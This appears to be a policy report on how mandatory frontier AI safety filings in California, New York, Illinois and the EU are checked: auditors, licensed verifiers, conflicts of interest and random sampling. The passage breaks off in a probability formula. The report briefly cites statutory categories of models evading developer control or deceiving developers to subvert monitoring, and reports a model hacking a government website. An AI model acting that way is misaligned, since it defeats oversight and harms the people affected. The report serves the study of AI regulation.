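# Third-party review and penalties for mandatory frontier AI safety reports

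## What developers must report, and what there is to check

The companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models use frontier AI safety reports to describe the dangers they have tested for, the precautions they take and any serious accidents. Companies first published these reports voluntarily. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now require them, and Australia has announced that it will too. The laws differ on deadlines and how much the public may read, but under all of them the company examines its own model and writes the report.

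Governments therefore have to decide who should check the reports and what should happen when one is false or incomplete. A checking system needs reviewers, a way to choose which reports they check, a method of review and a penalty. No frontier AI law enacted so far appears to combine government-hired reviewers, random selection of reports and fines. Some of these parts exist in AI law, some only in bills and proposals, and some in other regulated fields.

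### Who has to report

California was the first American state to act. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law on 29 September 2025; AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. The act applies to *frontier developers*, companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall on *large* frontier developers, whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up that relies on investors' money rather than revenue therefore has to produce fewer documents than an established company with the same model.

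The reports concern *catastrophic risk*. SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The definition does not cover biased decisions or unreliable answers, however many people they affect.

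The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended to replace a 2025 text, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) also have the same thresholds and definition of catastrophic risk. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, treats the three acts as one regulatory template with local additions.

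METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compared the four regimes in a guide it updated in July 2026. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American one, though the European AI Office can exempt a model above the threshold or include one below it. A Code of Practice explains how a company can comply and adds harmful manipulation to the list of risks. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code's safety chapter. Meta has not signed it, so it must show by other adequate means that it complies with the Act.

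| Law | Who it covers | Filing duties | Starting dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Public safety framework; public transparency report at each release; incident reports within 15 days; confidential summaries of internal-use risks, normally every three months | 1 January 2026 |
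| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | As in California, but with a more detailed framework, incident reports within 72 hours and a disclosure statement on ownership and contacts | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | As in California | As in California, but with incident reports within 72 hours, a disclosure statement and a yearly outside audit | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
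| EU AI Act with Code of Practice | Companies that train a model with more than 10^25 operations, with exceptions in both directions | Under the Code: framework and model report to the AI Office, with public summaries only where necessary; incident reports within 2 to 15 days | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

Australia does not belong in the table yet because it has only announced its plans. On 10 November 2026 its government said it would legislate for frontier AI companies and set up a regulator to enforce the rules. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six planned duties. Companies would have to maintain security controls, identify and manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation of their models, notify the government rapidly of incidents, publish safety and security frameworks, and respond to new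 standards as the technology changes. The announcement included no draft law, coverage threshold or starting date, and it did not define "rapidly". *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (Mayger, 2026) reported that officials were still writing the legislation.

### What the filings contain

A *filing* here means any safety document that a law requires a developer to publish or send to an authority. The American laws create four main kinds, and each has different readers.

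The **safety framework** (in the statutes, a "frontier AI framework") is the developer's written account of how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. SB 53 lists ten topics the framework must cover, including the thresholds at which the company considers a capability dangerous, the mitigations it then applies, its use of outside assessors, its procedure for deciding on a release, and the protection of model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model). Each large frontier developer must publish its framework on its website and review it at least once a year. If the developer materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

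The company must also comply with its own framework. This is the framework's most important feature, because it makes the company's promises legally binding. The developer, not the state, chooses the thresholds and mitigations. New York's text goes slightly further than California's because it requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, while SB 53 requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" it. Neither statute specifies how much detail is enough. New York's Department of Financial Services, which will house the office that administers the act, can write rules to fill such gaps, and those rules may require developers to send the framework directly to the office.

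Every frontier developer, large or not, must publish a **transparency report** before or when it makes a new or substantially modified model available to others. The report must give the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent of third-party evaluators' involvement, and the other steps they took under the framework. A developer can include all this in a longer document, such as the system cards that AI developers already publish with their models. Illinois also requires large developers' summaries to be in a machine-readable format.

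As written, Illinois's SB 315 requires developers to publish transparency reports from January 2027, when the act takes effect, but doesn't require the framework those reports refer to until a year later. The gap may matter little in practice, since the same large companies already need a framework under California law.

The European counterpart of the transparency report is the model report, which is more detailed but has a smaller audience. According to METR, a company that has signed the Code sends this report to the AI Office before it puts the model on the EU market. The report covers the model's architecture and capabilities, the risk analysis and the mitigations, and it must justify why the remaining risks are acceptable. The public receives a summary only if, and only to the extent that, assessing or reducing the risks requires one. The same rule applies to the company's framework,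 which goes to the regulator in full and to the public at most as a summary. California instead has developers publish both the transparency report and the framework online.

An **incident report** tells the authorities that something has gone wrong. SB 53 defines a *critical safety incident* as any of the following:

- unauthorised access to, or modification or theft of, model weights that results in death or bodily injury;
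- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its own developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

All frontier developers must report incidents, regardless of revenue. California requires them to report to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering an incident. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, which can start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, all three states require the developer to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The reports can be short. They give the date, why the event qualifies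 and a plain description. The states' reporting forms also have a field for whether the company was using the model internally.

SB 53 defines "incident" more narrowly than everyday usage does. In September 2026 it emerged that an OpenAI model had hacked an Australian government website; Mayger reported that it had not obtained sensitive personal data. A hack like that, which hurt nobody, would seem to fall under SB 53 only if the model had also deceived its developer in the way the last item describes. The EU Code has a broader list. Signatories must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten, and serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment within fifteen. They must then send updates at least every four weeks until they have resolved the matter, and a final report that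 includes a root cause analysis.

The **summary of risks from internal use** covers models that a company runs for its own purposes. Transparency reports miss these because they are required only when a developer makes a model available to third parties, and a company may use a powerful model for its own research for months before releasing it, or never release it. Large frontier developers must therefore send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. In California, a company may set another reasonable schedule itself, but in New York and Illinois the authority must agree to it. California's lawmakers originally intended these assessments to be public, but late amendments, listed in a bill analysis from the California Legislature, replaced publication with confidential summaries.

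Outsiders see only part of this material. Frameworks and transparency reports are public, but a developer may redact passages to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law. It must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. SB 53 does not require the developer to send the full text to the state, so officials who read a framework on the developer's website see the same redacted version as the public. Incident reports and internal-use summaries go only to officials, and the states exempt them from public-records requests. California is to publish a yearly report of anonymised incident totals from 2027, New York from 2028 and Illinois from 2029.

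### Why lawmakers began with self-reporting

California's legislature had earlier passed a stricter bill, SB 1047. According to the law firm ZwillGen, it would have required yearly third-party audits, safety procedures before training and the ability to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. In his veto statement, quoted in Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* (2025), he asked for rules "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", and he convened a group of experts to advise on them.

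SB 53 came out of that process. The legislature's reasons, given in the opening findings, were that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily but not all of them reported in a way that was "consistent and sufficient", and that the state needed timely and accurate information. The duty to disclose made this existing practice uniform. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* likewise interprets the law as a choice of disclosure over direct limits on what models may do, made because lawmakers believed later policy would need the information.

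There were also too few people to do the checking. An earlier version of SB 53, unlike the enacted law, required yearly third-party audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee explained in its analysis that the audits would start only in 2030, to give the "nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow.

The committee had included the audits, which were later dropped, to carry out the expert group's advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the group published in June 2025, based its principles on "trust but verify", and the committee took the group to be recommending third-party assessment alongside disclosure. The argument for pairing them is that the developer has the model, the test results and most of the relevant expertise. Someone who reads only the developer's summary cannot tell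 a careful test from a careless one, or a full account from a selective one. Unverified disclosure may therefore mislead a state that wants to learn about the risks.

A year into SB 53, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and a dozen co-authors developed the argument in *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen et al., 2026). They start from what they call an evidence dilemma. AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench ineffective policies, while late ones may leave society exposed to serious harm. They propose letting companies design their own risk management, requiring them to disclose the evidence behind it, and giving public bodies the power to verify their claims. Each year's filings should then inform the next round of policy. They write that California still has to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure the government receives enough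 information about serious incidents. Since working on the study, one contributor has moved to the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the filings, and others have moved to Anthropic and OpenAI, which must produce them.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California's act has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will have to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The advocacy group was arguing against SB 53 as a national model and had reason to stress its faults, but the statute's text largely supports the objection. SB 53 forbids materially false statements, protects employees who report violations and lets the attorney general sue. It also instructs the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports from developers. But it does not assign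 anyone to read and check the frameworks, transparency reports or internal-use summaries. California can therefore pursue a bad filing once someone suspects it, but has no routine process for finding one. Of the three states, only Illinois has added such a process, a yearly audit due to begin in 2028.

### Complete, true, adequate

"Verify" can mean several things, each requiring different work. For example, a large developer might write in its transparency report, "Following our framework, we tested the model for help with biological weapons; it stayed below our threshold for expert-level assistance, and an outside laboratory reviewed the tests."

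**Is it complete?** A reader can check this by comparing the report with the statute and the company's framework. The sentence includes an assessment and a result, but gives too little detail about the outside laboratory's role. The law requires the company to summarise the *extent* of third-party involvement, and "reviewed" could mean a month with the model or an afternoon with a slide deck. The report is also incomplete if the company promised tests for cyberattacks in its framework but mentions none in the report. A careful lawyer could do most of this checking from the documents alone. But if the company ran a test and left it out of the report, the lawyer would need internal records to discover the omission.

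**Is it true?** The company and the laboratory hold the evidence: test logs with dates and scores, the identity of the model version, the threshold as it stood before anyone saw the results, the laboratory's contract and its own write-up. The model version matters because if the company ran its tests in March, trained the model further in April and released it in May, it could defend every word of the sentence, yet readers would believe something about the released model that no test supports. The state laws prohibit materially misleading statements as well as false ones, but they excuse a statement that was reasonable and made in good faith. A reviewer would therefore also want to know what the staff understood when they wrote it.

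**Are the safeguards adequate?** Even if the records confirm the sentence in every detail, the threshold might be too high, the tests might have been too easy, or the testers might not have tried hard enough to draw out what the model can do. Records of what the company did can't settle whether it should have done something else. To judge that, a reviewer needs knowledge of biology and of AI testing, and probably time with the model itself. METR note that the EU Code recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days of access before a release, including, where security permits, access to versions of the model with few or no built-in refusals.

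A *deficient filing* is one that omits something the law requires or misstates something material. A filing that describes inadequate safeguards fully and honestly is not deficient. Third-party reviews likewise differ in what they cover. In a *compliance audit*, the reviewer checks whether the developer did what the law and its own framework require, while in an *adequacy review* the reviewer checks whether the safeguards are good enough, regardless of what the framework requires.

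American state law deals almost entirely with compliance. SB 53 requires a framework to explain how the developer reviews the adequacy of its mitigations before a release, which leaves the judgement to the developer. METR read the Illinois audit as procedural too, because the auditor must determine whether the company followed the required processes but is not told to assess whether its models are safe. The European rules come closer to addressing adequacy, because a company must justify the remaining risk to a regulator with enforcement powers.

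California may move in that direction. On 18 November 2026 Newsom released recommendations for state baseline safety standards, independent testing of companies during training, development and deployment, and wider incident reporting (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). These are proposals that the legislature would have to enact (Varona, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, 2026). With baseline standards, reviewers could measure a safeguard against something other than the company's own framework. Under SB 53 as enacted, a reviewer who found a weak safeguard would have no violation to report if the company had described it accurately and followed it.

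## Who chooses, pays and licenses the reviewers

If a company chooses its reviewer, pays the fee and decides whether to renew the contract, the reviewer has a reason to overlook problems in the company's filing. Financial auditors have long had this conflict of interest, and lawmakers who want outsiders to check frontier developers have to deal with it too.

For each of the main laws, bills and proposals, the table shows who chooses the reviewer, who pays, who sees the findings and who can end the engagement. A developer that signs the contract itself can normally also end it or decline to renew it.

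| Arrangement | Who selects | Who pays | Who sees the findings | Who can dismiss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois yearly audit (law, from 2028) | Developer | Developer | Developer, and the public through required publication | Developer |
| FRONTIER Act yearly audit (federal bill) | Developer | Developer | Developer first; public and officials within 30 days, with redactions | Developer |
| FRONTIER Act verification organisation (federal bill) | Developer, from a licensed list | Developer | Developer and Commerce Department at the same time; public with redactions | Developer; the department can revoke the licence |
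| California SB 813 (law, voluntary) | Developer, from designated bodies | Developer | Developer; the state receives yearly reports on the verifier's methods and funding | Developer; the state can end the designation |
| EU-appointed experts (law) | European Commission | Commission | Commission | Commission |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation, final phase (proposal) | Developer picks one verifier for each type of risk, the regulator another | Developers, through a fund the regulator runs | Regulator | Regulator can withdraw accreditation |
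| Evaluators inside the company (pledges) | No law decides | No law decides | No law decides | No law decides |

### Auditors hired by the developer

Illinois is the only US state that requires an outside audit of frontier developers. Under SB 315, a large frontier developer must retain an independent third party each year to audit its compliance. The duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after the company first qualifies as large if that is later. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit as a significant step beyond the California and New York laws. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (Cooley, 2026) describes it as a shift from documents that developers write about themselves to independent verification.

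The developer picks and pays the auditor, but the act regulates both of them. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the act has detailed requirements on auditors' competence and on screening for conflicts of interest. The bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) also lists rules on the auditor's access to the company and on reporting, keeping and publishing the results.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require a similar audit. It would apply to companies that had more than $50 million in revenue over the previous three years and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the same period. Because the revenue threshold is low, the bill could reach investor-funded start-ups that the state laws treat more lightly. Each company would have to retain a third party every year to audit whether it had followed its own safety framework. The auditor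 would need demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other, and the developer could not make the fee or its size depend on the result.

These rules would stop a company from buying a favourable opinion outright, but they would do less about the pressure on an auditor who hopes to keep the client next year. The bill's audit provisions neither require developers to rotate auditors nor limit their ability to replace one. Listed American companies must tell the securities regulator when they change auditors and whether they had disagreed with the previous one. Under the FRONTIER Act, however, a developer could quietly replace a strict auditor with a milder one before its next report.

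The developer would also control much of what others learned. It would have to give the auditor unredacted material, but could require the auditor to read it on company premises without taking notes. The developer would receive the report first, and within 30 days it would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to federal officials and to any state attorneys general who had opted in. A separate clause appears to entitle the Commerce Department to the full text of anything a developer redacts before publication. If so, officials could at least check whether the redactions hid a bad result.

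### Licensed verifiers

Licensing lets a government control who does the reviewing without doing it itself. The FRONTIER Act would require *very large* developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, to retain an independent verification organisation (IVO) in addition to the yearly audit. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the IVOs.

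In an adequacy review, the IVO would judge whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which the bill defines as one where a model's expected benefits outweigh that risk. At least every six months, it would send a report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer could not delay a bad report from reaching the government. If new information undermined a finding, the IVO would have seven days to file a supplementary report. The Under Secretary could also order another assessment at any time to reproduce or validate earlier findings.

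To get a licence, an organisation would have to submit its methods for approval and show that it was independent of the AI industry. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if models that the IVO had verified turned out not to meet the standard. The IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out, so it would have a strong reason to record any problems it found.

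The developer would still choose among the licensed organisations. The bill bans fees that depend on results in its audit provisions but not in its IVO provisions, which leave conflicts of interest to regulations that the Under Secretary would write. IVOs would also be immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm from models they had assessed, unless the plaintiff proved by clear and convincing evidence that wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. A careless IVO would therefore risk little except losing its licence. The duty to retain an IVO would start no earlier than a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first one with room for a client, so it would never start if no organisation qualified.

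The FRONTIER Act is still a bill. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral the same day to the House committees on energy and commerce and on science. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined AI package in December, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

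On 19 November Rep. Trahan released an outline of a substantial rewrite of the bill. The original version would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers on disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the original bill from Trahan's office lists the California, New York and Illinois acts as targets of this clause, so it would cover existing laws despite the word "new", and the federal audit would replace the Illinois one. Under the rewrite, state laws more protective than the federal act would survive. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) reported that the rewrite would also expand independent verification and let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards.

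Trahan had not released the bill's full text by 29 November (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Unless both houses pass the bill before the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), so they may prefer to wait and write a stronger version. *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) raised the question of whether Obernolte would keep supporting the rewritten bill.

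California already has a voluntary licensing law. On 9 September 2026 Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which allows the state's Government Operations Agency to designate IVOs, and AB 1405, which regulates AI auditors more generally. Neither law requires developers to commission an audit, but SB 813 may help those that do in court. If someone sues a company over harm from its model, the fact that the company had an audit under the statute is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the outcome. A law firm writing on Mondaq suggests that courts may treat the audit as a mitigating factor, but considers the exact meaning unclear.

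To be designated, an organisation will have to demonstrate expertise in assessing AI risks and in choosing the metrics and methods for doing so. It will then report yearly to the agency and the legislature on its methods, its governance and any funding that might affect its independence. The agency must also let companies reuse audits they commissioned to meet similar requirements elsewhere. This saves money, but an IVO may then rely partly on another reviewer's work.

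AB 1405 creates a registry, which is a lighter form of control than a licence. From 1 January 2029, anyone in California must register before selling or conducting a *covered AI audit*, which is an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system or model needs to comply with state law. Auditors register by giving their contact details, any certifications they hold, the laws they audit against and their standard operating procedure. According to the Mondaq summary, the state does not test their competence.

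The independence rules are stricter than the entry requirements. An auditor may not take a job if a financial, business, employment or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. It may not evaluate its own earlier work, or assign anyone who was responsible for the same subject at the client within the past 12 months. It must keep its reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. If an auditor breaks the rules, the agency can remove it from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. The rules still let the client choose and pay the auditor.

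On 18 September Newsom brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year with Executive Order N-9-26. The agency must publish its criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027. The Mondaq summary gives conflicting dates for opening the auditor registry, 1 May and 1 December 2027. Either way, registration will open more than a year before it becomes compulsory.

### Reviewers hired or assigned by the authority

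In the European Union, the regulator can choose its own reviewers. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the European AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model if the documents it has obtained are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel of independent experts that advises it. The European Commission, of which the office is part, can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. They must have relevant expertise and be independent of AI providers. The Commission can demand access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and can fine a company that refuses.

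These experts answer to the Commission, so the company can't dismiss them or withhold their fee if they report a problem. But the Commission decides case by case whether to use its Article 92 power, so the article does not guarantee that anyone will examine a particular filing or company.

The Commission also buys expertise in advance. In 2025 it opened a tender worth about €9 million for technical assistance on AI safety. Most of the work concerned specific risks, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Such contractors develop tests and risk models that the AI Office can use when it judges a company's report, but they are *contracted reviewers* only when they check a filing.

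No American law goes that far, but one proposal would. In August 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the advocacy group that had criticised SB 53 for lacking systematic verification, published *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan for federal regulation. Government examiners would do all the reviewing at first, because ARI believes no healthy market in verification exists yet. Some examiners would test models, and others would continuously inspect each company's safety practices, much as the Federal Reserve's standing teams supervise the largest banks.

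Private verifiers would start later, and only for types of risk where a designated official had certified that enough of them were available. At first, the government and an accredited IVO chosen by the developer would each examine the developer for every type of risk. In the final phase, a second IVO, assigned by the government, would replace the government's examiners in most cases. If the two reviewers' conclusions differed markedly, the regulator would investigate and could examine the developer again, so a lenient IVO would risk being exposed by a reviewer the developer had not chosen.

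Developers would pay for all of this through a fund that the regulator runs. ARI also proposes capping the share of an IVO's revenue that comes from any one developer, rotating IVOs and government teams periodically, and restricting people from moving between examiners and the companies they examine. The government would still do some examinations of every type, partly so that it could compare them with the private ones. It would never delegate adequacy reviews, because ARI considers what counts as safe enough to be a question of public policy.

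### Evaluators inside the company

An auditor who visits once a year gets out-of-date information about what an AI company is doing, so some developers and officials want outside evaluators to work on the company's premises while it trains and tests its models.

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to commit the company to accepting embedded third-party evaluators. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Both commitments are voluntary, and no statute determines who would choose the evaluators, who would pay them, whether they could take their findings to a regulator, or what would happen if a company asked them to leave.

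California has considered making such an arrangement official. In Executive Order N-9-26, Newsom asked for recommendations by 16 November 2026 on stationing IVOs at frontier developers and having IVOs verify the companies' frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments. The proposals he released on 18 November include independent testing but are not yet law.

Embedding reviewers in a company would improve their access but could weaken their independence. Reviewers who work beside a company's staff every day come to depend on them for information and may adopt their view of which risks are serious. Bank regulators with resident supervisors have the same difficulty, and rotation, as in ARI's plan, is one response. The reviewers' right to report outside the company matters even more than rotation. Without it, the company learns more about its own risks, but the authorities still depend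 on what the company writes.

### What happened in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on how reviewers are hired comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants with high pollution potential had to have a private auditor measure their emissions every year and report to the state pollution board. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the board to test an alternative over two years, and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

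The researchers studied 473 plants in the industrial regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly moved 233 of them to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors at random instead of letting plants choose them, and the auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of money from the plant. Independent technical staff visited a random sample of the plants soon after the audit and measured the same pollutants again. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors more if their readings came close to these *back-checks*.

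The back-checks gave auditors a reason to report honestly, because a false reading might now be caught. They also let the researchers measure how accurate the audits were, so the team back-checked plants under the old system too. Auditors there reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter (fine dust and soot), but the back-checks showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, low enough for a plant to pass but not so low as to look suspicious.

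Under the new system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it was above it. Auditors who worked under both systems during the same period also reported more truthfully when the researchers assigned and paid them. Their training and equipment were the same in both settings, but the systems differed in whom the auditors had to please and whether anyone would check their work.

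Plants under the new system also polluted less. In a later survey, their emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of the other plants, or about a fifth of the typical spread among plants. The reductions came mainly from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the pollution board. So accurate reports seem to have changed behaviour where a regulator was likely to act on them.

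The experiment tested random assignment, central payment, back-checks and the bonus for accuracy together, so it can't show how much each contributed to the improvement. A government that adopted only central payment could not assume it would get the full effect.

### Applying the lesson to a handful of developers

Central payment would be the easiest part to copy. A regulator could charge a few rich companies a fee and pay the reviewers from it, as ARI proposes. Reviewers would then no longer bill the companies they review, and the fee would be small compared with what these companies spend on AI.

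Random assignment is harder in a market as small as frontier AI. Gujarat had hundreds of plants, so once they no longer chose their own auditors, an auditor had little to lose by displeasing any one of them. There may be only half a dozen frontier developers. A reviewer assigned to one of them this year will probably meet it again soon, and may hope to sell it other services or get a job there. There may also be only one or two organisations competent to review a particular danger, so there would be little to randomise. Even with a very short list of reviewers, assignment by the authority would stop a developer from shopping for a lenient one.

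A cap on the share of revenue a reviewer earns from one client would also limit the number of reviewers when there are few developers. Suppose six developers each commission one review a year at the same price, and no reviewer may earn more than 25 per cent of its income from a single developer. A reviewer with no other income then needs at least four clients, so the market can support only one such firm. In ARI's final phase, two verifiers would examine each developer in each of five areas of risk. Six developers would then need 60 examinations per cycle, enough in principle for up to 15 verifiers with four clients each, or fewer if the government kept some of the work for itself. An accounting firm with many other customers could meet the cap more easily, but it might also want to sell those developers tax advice or consulting.

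Back-checks would also work here for some kinds of finding. A second reviewer can look at the same test logs, confirm the date and model version, or rerun a test if the company has preserved the model. The FRONTIER Act's power to order an assessment that reproduces earlier findings could be used for this, particularly if the Under Secretary assigned the assessment to a different IVO. An opinion that safeguards are adequate is harder to back-check, because competent reviewers may honestly disagree. With a few reviews a year, a regulator would also struggle to tell a dishonest reviewer from an unlucky one, and would have very little data on which to base a bonus for accuracy.

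Gujarat's auditors also knew how to measure dust, and better incentives helped because the main problem was dishonesty. Honest AI reviewers may still miss a flaw because few people know how to look for it, and changing who pays the reviewers will not fix that.

### The dispute over private verification

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later worked on AI in the White House, proposed in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that government authorise and oversee private organisations to certify developers that opt in. Certified developers would be protected from tort lawsuits (civil claims for damages) when customers misused their models, giving developers a reason to join without a mandate. Private bodies could also hire specialists and revise their standards faster than an agency could write rules.

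Because the scheme is voluntary, the least careful company can stay out. Certifiers that need clients may also compete by being easy to satisfy, in which case a developer could get legal protection without much scrutiny and victims would lose a remedy. To prevent this, Ball would have the government oversee the certifiers. If a certifier lost its authorisation for negligence, its clients would lose their protection too, so developers would have a reason to avoid lax certifiers. That works only if the government can recognise a lax certifier before an accident exposes it, which requires technical staff of its own. California's SB 813 is also voluntary but offers developers much less protection, since an audit is only one fact for a court to consider.

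Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argues that outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Clearances matter because testing whether a model could help build a weapon may require comparing its answers with secret information. Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced a bill on 10 November 2026 that would give the National Security Agency 30 days, extendable by another 30, to examine covered models before release.

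Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed and promotes the IVO model, replies that the technology is hard to measure and moves faster than any law. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, wants competing verifiers that improve their own methods and lose their licences if their work fails in practice. Fathom is defending its own model, but ARI partly agrees. ARI expects the government to keep up with the difficulty of the work but probably not its volume as developers and models multiply. Fathom, in turn, wants officials to have more power to make companies close gaps early. The two groups differ mainly on whether government examination must come first and remain permanently.

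The FRONTIER Act and ARI differ more on liability. The Act's near-total immunity for IVOs is meant to attract organisations into a business where one mistake could bring ruinous lawsuits. ARI would give verifiers limited protection, and only while government examiners were reviewing the same things. Once the public relied mainly on the private examination, verifiers would be liable for negligence.

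The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, warned in September 2026 that the industry could capture its verifiers. This can happen without bribery, because verifiers draw their staff from the same small profession as the companies, rely on the companies for access and income, and may hope to work for them later. Over time, they can come to judge safeguards by what the industry finds reasonable. The companies also have influence before any review begins. Anthropic and OpenAI both took part in negotiations over the Illinois law, according to Capitol News Illinois, as cited in Broadband Breakfast.

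Defenders of private verification can fairly reply that public officials are open to capture too. Government examiners also need the companies' cooperation and leave for better-paid jobs in the industry, so ARI would apply rotation and employment restrictions to both them and private verifiers. The FRONTIER Act would require IVOs to disclose their funding sources and the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, to report annually on the IVOs' independence. These measures would make capture easier to notice, but they would not stop a developer from choosing its own verifier.

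Ball and Fathom both rely on the threat of revoking a reviewer's licence, so the regulator must also be willing to revoke one. When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after the Enron scandal, the number of firms able to audit the largest American companies fell from five to four. Frontier AI might start with fewer than four qualified reviewers. If only two organisations were qualified to assess a model's ability to help make biological weapons, an official might hesitate to revoke one's licence because every developer would then have to use the other. A government that had its own examiners could revoke the licence and do the work itself until another reviewer qualified.

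## How filings are sampled, and what a sample can reveal

Even a government with good reviewers will have few of them, and checking one filing properly may take weeks of work with test logs, staff and the model. An authority can reduce this work by thoroughly checking only a sample of filings, or of claims within a filing. If it picks the sample at random, developers have a reason to prepare every filing as if someone will check it, and the authority can estimate how common deficient filings are among those it didn't review.

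None of the frontier AI laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union appears to require random sampling. Sampling is still only an idea for AI safety filings, although inspectors in other fields have used it for decades.

### The chance of finding a deficient filing

Six large developers could easily produce 40 filings a year: one framework and four quarterly summaries of internal-use risks each, plus ten transparency reports between them. Suppose four of the 40 are deficient and a reviewer checks ten at random. Assume for now that the reviewer recognises every deficient filing in the sample, although real reviewers miss some.

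The reviewer misses all four only if all ten picks come from the 36 sound filings. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a. If there are N filings, D of them are deficient and the reviewer checks n, the chance of finding at least one deficient filing is:

1 − C(N−D, n) / C(N, n)

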